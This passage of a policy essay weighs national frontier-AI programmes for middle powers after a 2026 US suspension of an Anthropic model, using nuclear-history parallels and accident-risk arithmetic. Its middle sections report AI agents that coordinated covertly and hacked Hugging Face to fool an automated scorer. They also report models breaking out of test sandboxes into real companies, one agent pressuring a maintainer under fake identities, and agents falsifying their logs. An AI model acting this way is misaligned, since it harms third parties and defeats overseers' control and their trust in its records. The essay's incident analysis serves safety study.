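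Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, point out in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) how quickly the allies' position had changed. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos. On 30 June the company was still negotiating with Washington over access for its international partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain got no exemption.

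The practical harm to allies was probably small, because nobody can have come to depend on Fable in three days and its users could go back to the model they had used the week before. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, did complain that British researchers had been studying Fable, companies testing it and hospitals trying it out, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of reactions collected by Euronews.

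### Why the suspension strengthened the case for national control

Europeans were already worried about an American kill switch before June. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) warned that American export controls, sanctions and cloud contracts explicitly reserved a right to end access for reasons of foreign policy. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment and sovereignty in AI, in a speech at RUSI, a London defence institute. Sceptics could still answer that the United States was unlikely to cut off its allies' access.

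With its restrictions on Anthropic, Washington cut off Europeans' access to leading American technology for the first time, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico article. The European Commission responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

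Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks Washington did not mean to hurt its allies and never seriously considered them. Officials were worried about cyberattacks at home, and export controls were the strongest tool they could use at short notice. Being overlooked should worry an ally more than a deliberate threat would, because a government that wants a concession will usually restore access once it gets one. The Skybolt missile, which the Pentagon dropped for its own reasons, is a closer parallel than de Gaulle's question about trading New York for Paris. But Macmillan could take his complaint to Kennedy within days. In June 2026, Anthropic seems to have done much of the persuading in Washington, and its commercial interests happened to match the allies' wish to have the model back.

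The suspension also gave supporters of central command a good example, because officials believed a model was dangerous and a single order withdrew it from everyone in under seven hours. If Britain, France and Japan had each held a copy of the weights, Washington would have had to persuade three governments, any of which might have disagreed about the evidence. Such disagreement would have been useful if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but dangerous if Sacks was right. The events of June therefore support national control as a way to secure supply, but give no reason to think that more controllers would make AI safer.

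### The competing plans

Under Leicht's plan, the most ambitious, the European Union, Canada and Australia would lead a coalition to build its own frontier system. He roughly guesses that this would cost $500 billion over four years. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be off by a lot, but he thinks they are of the right order of magnitude.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost |
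|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters on side, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies in member countries | $25 billion |
| Rented and government computers to start on | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with programming | $3 billion |

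The data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. These figures are far higher than the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a leading training run in 2026, but that projection covers only the training run. Leicht points out that a developer also needs computing power for experiments, further training after the main run, and the AI agents that now do much of its programming. He also allows about $40 billion for some 3,000 technical staff, or more than $3 million per person per year, because the project could not offer them shares in a company about to go public.

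Leicht thinks the coalition might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting if all went well. But it would need American-designed chips throughout, and Washington could block their sale. He therefore proposes a "coercion shield", a threat to withhold supplies that American chip companies need, such as the Dutch machines used to make the most advanced chips. He hopes this would lead Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to argue for the project in Washington. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since all three need American military protection. He also doubts that any of this will happen, and says some readers will take his essay as proof that the project is impossible.

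*Capability club*, written for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) before an AI summit in India in February 2026, proposes a cheaper plan in which middle powers would share research and computing facilities. They would also offer their services to poorer countries that must otherwise choose between American and Chinese AI. The club would try to reduce costs by betting on new approaches, for example in robotics. Leicht thinks such bets are unlikely to succeed, because a company with far more computers would probably find a promising new approach first. ECFR accepts that any new approach would still need a lot of computing power. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would cost €20 billion, about a twentieth of Leicht's figure.

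Other critics of dependence want to replace more than the models. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra campaigns for EuroStack, a plan to build up European suppliers of everything from chips to software, with public purchasing to give them a market. This would leave fewer places where a foreign order could interrupt European services, but it would not by itself produce a frontier model. By one estimate, a fully European digital supply chain would cost $300 billion over a decade. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) warns that countries seeking self-reliance might build incompatible systems, which would be a particular problem for allies whose armed forces have to work together.

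Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, take their answer from Japan. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large civilian nuclear industry, a stock of separated plutonium and the skills to build a bomb fairly quickly. What they call AI latency would leave Europe without a frontier system in normal times but able to produce a good-enough one in a crisis. Participating countries would:

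- keep a permanent team that adapts open-weight models and distils stronger ones
- hold good data and enough computing power for serious training on their own soil
- train people in every stage of building and running a model
- practise moving public services from one supplier's model to another
- agree in advance which events, such as sudden export restrictions, would set off a rapid build-up

This would be far cheaper than Leicht's project, and much of the spending would be useful even if no crisis came. But the comparison with Japan makes the plan look stronger than it is. Plutonium keeps for decades, and a bomb built late works as well as one built early, whereas a country that starts training a model in a crisis starts behind. No government could train a new model in the few hours that the June order allowed, so the most useful part of the plan on the first day would be the practised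 switch to an open-weight model already running at home. Matthias Hein, a researcher at the University of Tübingen quoted by The Decoder, warns that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing such models.

If governments relied on latency, the number of national frontier systems would stay low in quiet times but rise quickly in a crisis, when governments would have the least time to test new systems for safety.

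A less expensive course is to negotiate better access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, also quoted by The Decoder, thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. The University of Surrey recommends guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. The June order shows why, since no contract with Anthropic could have kept the model running against an instruction from Washington. But the government giving the guarantee might itself want to suspend access, so the guarantee would protect an ally only as far as the ally could penalise a breach.

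Surrey's researchers also want Britain to run frontier models on British soil, to protect against a "foreign kill switch". These models would still need the supplier's support, which Washington could restrict. The controls lifted on 30 June covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

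Britain is once again trying to combine independence with American equipment. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, accepts that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology and that relying on it reduces sovereignty, but argues that Britain can develop AI without giving up its autonomy or its alliance. British technology policy has put the relationship with Washington first for two decades, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), and this may be hard to change. Britain did not sign a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU in autumn 2026 that called for measures to control frontier AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

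### When each plan makes sense

Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that a middle power's choice should depend on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together these two factors give four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a few have systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has both the motive and the means to keep the best ones for itself. Allies would most want Leicht's project in this world, but it would also be hardest to carry out, because Washington would have the strongest reason to deny them chips. Winter-Levy and his colleagues suggest that some middle powers should instead make themselves indispensable to the frontier supply chain,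 so that cutting them off would hurt the United States too. They think this leverage would help in almost every future.

If the gap is large but progress is slow, a coalition has more time to catch up, and a negotiated access deal stays useful for longer. If progress is fast but the gap is small, governments can get good models from several suppliers, and being able to switch between them matters more than owning one. If progress is slow and the gap is small, governments have little reason to spend $500 billion on something they can download almost for free. AI latency works best when the gap is small, because the fallback is then nearly as good as what the country has lost.

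Governments do not know which of these worlds they are in, and the two variables affect each other. If AI agents speed up research at the leading companies and outsiders get only weaker agents, fast progress will widen the gap between them. Cheap measures that work in several worlds, such as practising a switch between suppliers, are therefore easier to defend than spending $500 billion on a plan that works in only one.

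### Expensive, obsolete and not credible?

McNamara called independent nuclear forces expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility. The objection about expense applies more strongly to a national AI programme. Britain and France each paid for a nuclear force alone, whereas Leicht thinks no middle power could fund a frontier AI programme by itself. But a successful AI company earns money, and the public could later sell part of its stake, provided the company finds customers. Leicht expects governments might have to push their own businesses to use the coalition's model even when American ones were on sale, and if the model was worse, the whole economy would suffer.

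Obsolescence is an even bigger problem. Britain's Polaris missiles were in service from 1968 to 1996, with one very costly upgrade. Leicht thinks that reaching the AI frontier would help for about three months, and then the coalition would need another model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models already trail the leaders by between three months and more than six. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, told the Science Media Center that the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had "fallen far behind" over two years.

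A lag in months also means more when progress is fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measures an AI system's capability and doubles every six months. A follower six months behind is half as capable as the leader. If the number doubles every four months, the same lag leaves the follower with about 35% of the leader's capability (2 to the power of −1.5). Outsiders may also be unable to tell how large the gap is. If the best models go only to the American government and a few chosen firms, nobody else can test them or train a follower on their answers.

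The size of the lag, and how much it matters, also depend on the task. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model and several older American ones could do everything that alarmed officials in June. But the company also claims that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. A six-month-old model is good enough for translating a ministry's documents, but it is riskier for defending a power grid, because attackers may have a newer one.

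The charge about credibility mostly falls away. A government that uses its own AI to look for flaws in its own networks is not risking suicide, as McNamara thought a small nuclear power would be. It does need a credible threat to manage without its supplier. Let F be the value to a country of the foreign frontier system, and S the value of the best system it could run by itself. The country should be willing to make concessions worth up to

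F − S

to keep its access. If F is 100 and the country has no alternative, the supplier can demand concessions worth up to 100. If the country has an alternative worth 70, the supplier can demand only 30, even if the alternative is never switched on. ECFR says that Washington has already used its lead in technology to press Britain for concessions on trade and regulation, so this kind of bargaining is not hypothetical.

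This is a partial answer to Leicht's case against "fast followers", companies that stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that a follower is useless if Washington withholds the best systems and unnecessary if it doesn't. But Washington may cut off access for 18 days and then restore it, and a follower would cover the interruption. A supplier that never cuts anyone off can also demand something in return for continued access. Leicht accepts that followers reduce American leverage a little. His argument is much stronger if progress is fast and restrictions are tight, because S might then be 10 and the country would be almost as exposed as if it had nothing.

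### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful as a warning against giving one person enormous power. But an American president is elected, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors and seem to face few consequences if they stray from their stated missions.

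The essay understates how far the government can override a company. When Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, the government issued an order and the company obeyed. Still, private ownership complicates an ally's position. In 1962 Macmillan needed the consent of one foreign government, while a prime minister who relies on a frontier model today needs both the company and its government to keep the service running.

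War on the Rocks also compares nuclear weapons and AI on what the Pentagon calls "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under control. Governments keep nuclear weapons under military guard, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as they can. The essay concludes that surety is much harder to achieve for AI, and cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. More national programmes would give more organisations the difficult job of keeping AI safe, secure and under control, although a government that kept its model for official use would not face the commercial pressure to spread it.

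The nuclear comparison is weaker still because model weights can be copied. A country that gives away a bomb has one fewer, but someone can steal weights without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. To help Israel, France had to supply a reactor, and both governments knew what was being transferred. R Street Institute points out that export controls depend on physical goods that officials can count and track. The June order could work only because the weights had stayed on servers under Anthropic's control. McNamara's warning that one force would encourage others is therefore more serious for AI, since a careless ally could give away a complete working system. Chips, however, are still physical and scarce, so they resemble plutonium more than the weights do.

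Nuclear weapons deter attack without being used, but businesses and public services use frontier AI all day, so a supplier that cuts them off also harms itself. Rozenshtein suggested that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which helps to explain why the suspension was short. The prospect of such harm protects customers less when the model is restricted, like Mythos, which has few foreign users and earns little from them. Governments want such models for their own security, so they may have the least protection against losing the models they care about most.

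A nuclear test also showed the world that a country had the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty used a test date to define which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states. No comparable event shows that a country has frontier AI. ECFR counts 73 "cutting-edge" models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from everywhere else, but a stricter definition would give very different numbers. American pressure on allies worked only before they had tested a bomb, and with AI neither side would know when that stage had passed. An ally could build up its capacity gradually, with the same engineers and computers that run its ordinary services, and describe every step as industrial policy.

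AI models become outdated quickly, which gives the United States leverage over allied programmes. A British missile force cut off from American support would decay slowly, whereas an AI programme cut off from new chips might fall badly behind within a year. The United States would not need to block an allied programme at the start, because it could withhold chips later. However, an old model can still find unrepaired flaws in software, so a programme may lose its strategic value long before it stops being dangerous.

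### The political lessons that survive

Because of these differences, most of the deterrence argument does not apply to frontier AI. Gallois wanted an enemy to fear French retaliation, and a French language model does not threaten anyone in that way. The nuclear record is more useful for understanding how allies bargain with their patron.

The United States stopped West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons while they had none and depended on American protection. Every middle power is now in roughly that position on frontier AI. Leicht expects the United States to draw members away from any coalition one at a time, perhaps by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls, and the nuclear record suggests that this would often work. But Kennedy agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles in 1962 because he needed Macmillan. Dutch, Japanese and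 South Korean companies play roles in the chip industry that American companies cannot easily fill, so their governments have more to bargain with than their lack of frontier models suggests.

Some of the demand for national AI is about status, which Macmillan admitted was also a reason Britain wanted Polaris. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded to the suspension by listing France's nuclear electricity, engineers and technology companies and calling on the country to rearm technologically. A reliable subscription to an American model won't satisfy politicians who want a French one, just as the offer of Polaris did not satisfy de Gaulle.

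West Germany is the best precedent for governments that mainly want dependable access. It renounced nuclear weapons in return for protection and a seat in NATO's nuclear planning group. Under an equivalent arrangement for AI, Washington would warn allies before suspending a model, show them the evidence behind the decision and give them a chance to object. After June, Anthropic promised early access to its models, joint testing and prompt warnings about new jailbreaks, but it made those promises to the American government. It hoped they might become a template for global coordination, though when it wrote that, its international partners had not yet regained access to Mythos.

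## Would more national AI programmes mean more accidents?

If Britain, France, Japan and others built frontier AI programmes of their own, more organisations would be in a position to make a serious mistake. The simplest way to put a number on this is to suppose that every programme has the same chance p of a serious accident each year, and that accidents in different programmes are independent. If n programmes run for t years, the chance of at least one accident is

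1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Here 1 − p is the chance that one programme has no accident in a year, and n × t is the total number of years that all the programmes run, added together. The table shows the chance of at least one accident in ten years.

| Yearly risk per programme | 1 programme | 2 programmes | 5 programmes | 10 programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
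| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% | 87% |

If each programme has a 2% chance of an accident each year, one programme has about an 18% chance of an accident within ten years, and five have about a 64% chance between them. For the five together to be as safe as the one, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.4%. These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the yearly risk for a frontier AI programme, and it would depend heavily on how bad an event has to be to count as an accident.

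The chance of at least one accident matters most if a single accident would be a catastrophe for everyone. For accidents that a country can recover from, such as a long power cut, the expected number of accidents is a better guide. This is n × p × t, which over ten years gives 0.2 accidents for one programme and 1 for five programmes.

Programmes would also differ a lot in size. If accidents happen in proportion to use, the total risk depends on how much work all the programmes do together. New programmes would mostly add to that work, since the United States would be unlikely to run fewer models because Britain had one. If five governments instead divided the work of one programme equally, each would have a fifth of the risk and the total would not change.

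The added risk might still be small. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the rest of the G7 has about a fourteenth as much AI computing power as the United States. If risk were proportional to computing power, programmes using all of that additional power would raise a ten-year risk of 18% from American programmes alone to a total of just under 20%. But risk may not be proportional to computing power, because one badly set up test in a small data centre can do a lot of damage.

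### How often developers lost control in 2026

Several well-funded developers lost control of their models in 2026, which provides some evidence about smaller accidents. The main cases all came from tests of hacking ability, in which an AI agent tries to break into a simulated computer system. Testers usually switch off some safeguards to learn what the model can do without them.

On 8 July, OpenAI started a test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents began to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn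 how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get round.

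OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for others, as well as some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. The security team rebuilt it, but the people in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 8 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the same day. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

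Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the connection open. The earliest case dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

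Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta admitted in August that its model had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) traced the problem to internet access that Irregular had given the model by mistake. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage.

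The closest case to a national programme comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity went on for about three days before a general security alert exposed it. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

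Some of these incidents were strictly accidents, because the models treated real companies as part of an exercise. OpenAI's case was closer to unauthorised use by the system itself, because many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on anyway. Both are relevant to how often a developer loses control, because no person intended either.

The published rates are hard to compare. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000, while AISI found unapproved actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI had also deliberately left the internet open, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route. Even at the lower rate, a programme that carried out 10,000 similar runs a year would have about a 19% chance of at least one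 incident in any given year.

If a small break-in counts as an accident, the yearly risk in 2026 was far above 2%, since four of the largest American developers had one within a few months. The attempts by agents at AISI failed. Other developers may have had break-ins without noticing. None of the cases led to known deaths or lasting damage, and nobody knows how many incidents of this size to expect for every disaster. A government that gives up its own programme is still exposed to accidents elsewhere, because the harm can fall on countries that had no part in the test. OpenAI's agents reportedly hacked an Australian government website too.

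### Failures with a common cause

Irregular ran tests for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also got onto the internet during one of these tests, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had given a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real website. Models from several developers then attacked the website in a small fraction of runs. A spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that three of the developers' incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

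Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which its three incidents came from three different scenarios, all with an open internet connection. On either account, the cases at the four developers are closer to one accident than to four, so they are weaker evidence about how careful each developer is than a simple count suggests.

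Allied national programmes would probably have even more in common. Most would use Nvidia chips, and several might start from the same open-weight model. Even Leicht's proposed coalition would use foreign AI agents to help with its programming.

Suppose that half of each programme's 2% yearly risk comes from faults of its own, and the other half from a shared fault that would hit every programme at once. The chance of at least one accident among five programmes in ten years then falls from 64% to about 45%. But the chance that all five have an accident in the same year at some point in those ten years rises from about one in 30 million to almost 10%. Five accidents at once could be much worse than five spread over the decade. If one country's AI system shuts down its power grid, its neighbours can send electricity, but they can't if the same fault has shut down their own grids.

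The Hugging Face attack shows how quickly copies of a model can fail together. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the shared message board during the main part of the attack, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. These agents ran on only a couple of models. If five governments ran copies of one open-weight model, each would have sovereign control of its own system, but the number of systems would provide little protection because an input that made one copy misbehave would probably work on the others.

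Using different models does not guarantee independent failures either, because one system's misbehaviour can make it easier for another to misbehave. OpenAI reports that, during AISI's tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. If more countries ran their own agents on the open internet, there would be more chances for this to happen, because going from two programmes to five raises the number of pairs that could interact this way from one to ten.

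Concentrating control does not remove common causes of failure. If every ally used one American system, they would all share any fault in it. Programmes with different models, suppliers and testers would protect best against simultaneous failure, but they would also be the most expensive way to run several programmes.

### Can programmes learn from each other's accidents?

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July helped its competitors discover a problem that dated back to at least April. Anthropic began its review two days later, found suspicious runs and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. By 29 July, Irregular had told OpenAI that its models were affected too, and it alerted the other developers at around the same time. If OpenAI had been a secret government laboratory and had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on testing with an open connection.

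Several programmes can therefore be safer in one respect, because one may find a fault that the others have missed. But to make up for their greater number, they would have to learn much faster than one programme could by itself. If five programmes start with a 2% yearly risk and each cuts its risk by a fifth every year, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is about 36%, compared with 64% if the yearly risk stayed at 2%. A single programme that learned at the same speed would have a chance of about 9%.

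National programmes would also have to tell each other what went wrong, and the record of disclosure so far is poor. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports of AI agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure. Of the reports, 24% fully explained the cause and only 12% identified the exact model and version. These figures exclude incidents that nobody reported.

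Google, for example, saw no need to announce the break-ins because it thought the safety checks had worked, and it confirmed them in September only after the Wall Street Journal had found out. That is reasonable if disclosure is meant to warn people about harm, but less so if it is meant to help others avoid the same mistake, since a model that stops itself in one company's test may not do so in another's.

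Outsiders also struggle to check what companies do disclose. A critic of Irregular's report told The Record that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

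The inquiry at OpenAI was much smaller. Its three researchers spent a total of six days on the premises, focused on events from one week in July, and did not examine the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but such falsification could make it harder to learn from accidents by reading the logs.

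It is also unclear how well the lessons of the summer's cases have spread. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, more than two months after those cases became public. During tests that involved a different firm, Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not get any private data.

### How safe would a new state programme be?

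A government that starts a frontier programme now would have less experience than the companies that lost control in 2026. It would also be under pressure to catch up, and it might want to keep much of the work secret.

AISI's case shows that experience does not always prevent mistakes. The institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, and testing these models is its job. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and by its own account it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. A country without such an institute would probably be slower to notice that a similar decision had become dangerous.

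Secrecy would make it harder to pass on warnings. Even at OpenAI, a private company with no formal security clearances, the observations from May failed to reach the people who needed them in July. In a defence ministry, an engineer who notices something odd may not be allowed to discuss it with other teams. Victims might also never hear that a model had broken into their systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, but an intelligence agency whose model broke into a foreign company would have strong reasons not to tell the company.

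Testing is already rushed. Irregular says developers typically want the results of thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Leicht expects a coalition that reached the frontier to need another model about three months later, so it would face the same rush several times a year. If the leading programme has a yearly accident risk of 2%, and haste and inexperience give each of four newcomers a yearly risk of 4%, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is about 84%.

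The argument for optimism is that a new programme can copy what the leaders learned from their own failures. Most of the failures in 2026 had fairly ordinary remedies, such as checking that a test is really cut off from the internet and having someone watch it while it runs. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were off limits. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. A new programme could leave out such tasks from the start, or give agents an acceptable way to give up, with almost no extra effort.

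A small programme may also run systems that are less able to cause trouble. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of computing to reason about their tasks, which a programme short of chips could not do. In AISI's tests, one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unapproved actions, and five of the seven models took none. If these advantages cut the yearly risk of each of the four newcomers to 0.5%, the ten-year chance of at least one accident among all five programmes would be about 33%, well above the 18% for the leader alone but far below 84%.

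A programme that stays six months behind the leaders has a further advantage, because by the time its models can do something dangerous, someone else has usually seen a similar model do it. This advantage depends on the leaders publishing what they find. It also disappears if the programme catches up, which is the political purpose of most national programmes.

However, weaker models may behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of the three Claude models continued its attack after signs appeared that the targets were real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases, but they suggest that a government using an older model might go without improvements in behaviour as well as ability.

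Copied safeguards can also fail in a new setting. OpenAI had given its isolated agents a shared internal service so they could work without the internet, and the agents used it as a message board. Perrow's theory of normal accidents predicts this kind of interaction. A newcomer that copied the arrangement before July would have copied its weakness. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, so a safeguard that suits a new programme's first model may not suit its second.

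On the whole, the optimistic case is strong for a programme that is open about its work and willing to move slowly. A secret programme might still be reasonably safe itself, because it could read everyone else's reports and fix the same faults. But it would publish nothing, so the other programmes would get none of the safety benefit that is supposed to come from having several. A government body can be more open. AISI published its findings within days of the incident and plans an independent review with METR.

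### Accidents in military use

Many governments want their own AI partly for their armed forces, where mistakes can kill people directly. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks looks at Britain, which plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner of a Ukrainian laboratory that will let it train military AI on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems.

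The usual safeguard is to require a person to approve what the system proposes, but this helps only if the person checks properly. War on the Rocks cites reports from Gaza of officers who spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target that an AI system had identified. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would let four wrongful strikes through, while a hurried one who catches 10% would let through 18, compared with 20 if there were no reviewer.

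This problem can arise even without many national programmes. During the Iran war, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because of outdated data. An AI system had reportedly identified the target, and the people who reviewed it missed the error. If these reports are right, the country with the most advanced AI made the kind of mistake that people fear from less experienced countries.

More national programmes could still add to the danger, because military AI shortens the time commanders have to decide. If a British system wrongly reports an attack and a Russian system reacts quickly to the British response, both governments may have little time to discover the mistake. Competition could also weaken safeguards. War on the Rocks points out that guardrails may put a military at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none, and every government with its own system would have to decide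 whether to accept that disadvantage.

But Britain will use military AI whether or not it has its own frontier model, and relying on a foreign supplier carries accident risks too. A technical fault at the supplier could interrupt a system during an operation. British testers can examine American models only if the companies cooperate, so the armed forces may rely on a model whose weaknesses nobody in Britain has been able to study. A War on the Rocks article calls for Britain to make testing mandatory and to be open about how its forces use AI. Parliament could require a British developer by law to allow testing, but if an American company refused, Britain could do little except stop using its model.

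## Who could use a national AI system without authority?

A national AI system could be misused even if the programme running it avoided accidents. A foreign state or a criminal group could steal the model weights. An insider could misuse a valid login, and officials or political leaders could use the system outside the law. The system could also exceed its orders on its own. More national programmes would probably make theft easier, but their effect on the other risks is more mixed.

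### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would a missing warhead. An army can also try to recover a stolen warhead, but a model's owner cannot recall the stolen copy or any further copies the thief has made. The thief can also change the model. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing.

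Once a thief can run a model's weights, no code lock like those on American nuclear weapons can prevent their use. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Some newer chips can hide the decrypted weights even from the computer's administrators, as long as the chip has no flaw.

The size of the model's weights file helps defenders somewhat. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours. If the data centre limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes nearly four months. To run the model, the thief then needs advanced chips, which a large state has and a criminal group might rent.

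Intelligence agencies also lose valuable files. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools built by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. A month later, attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA's failure to protect its tools therefore harmed a close American ally. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

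In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels for model weights, each meant to keep out a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
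| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Security experts make mistakes too. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, ran the tests in which several developers' models reached the internet in 2026.

It is hard to tell which level any developer has reached. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, this information is not public, and researchers sometimes still keep weights on their work machines, including laptops. The speaker expects developers to move the weights into data centres. Anthropic gave a partial answer in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with security measures aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that these could stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's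 own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which suggests that a hostile intelligence service might have been able to do the same.

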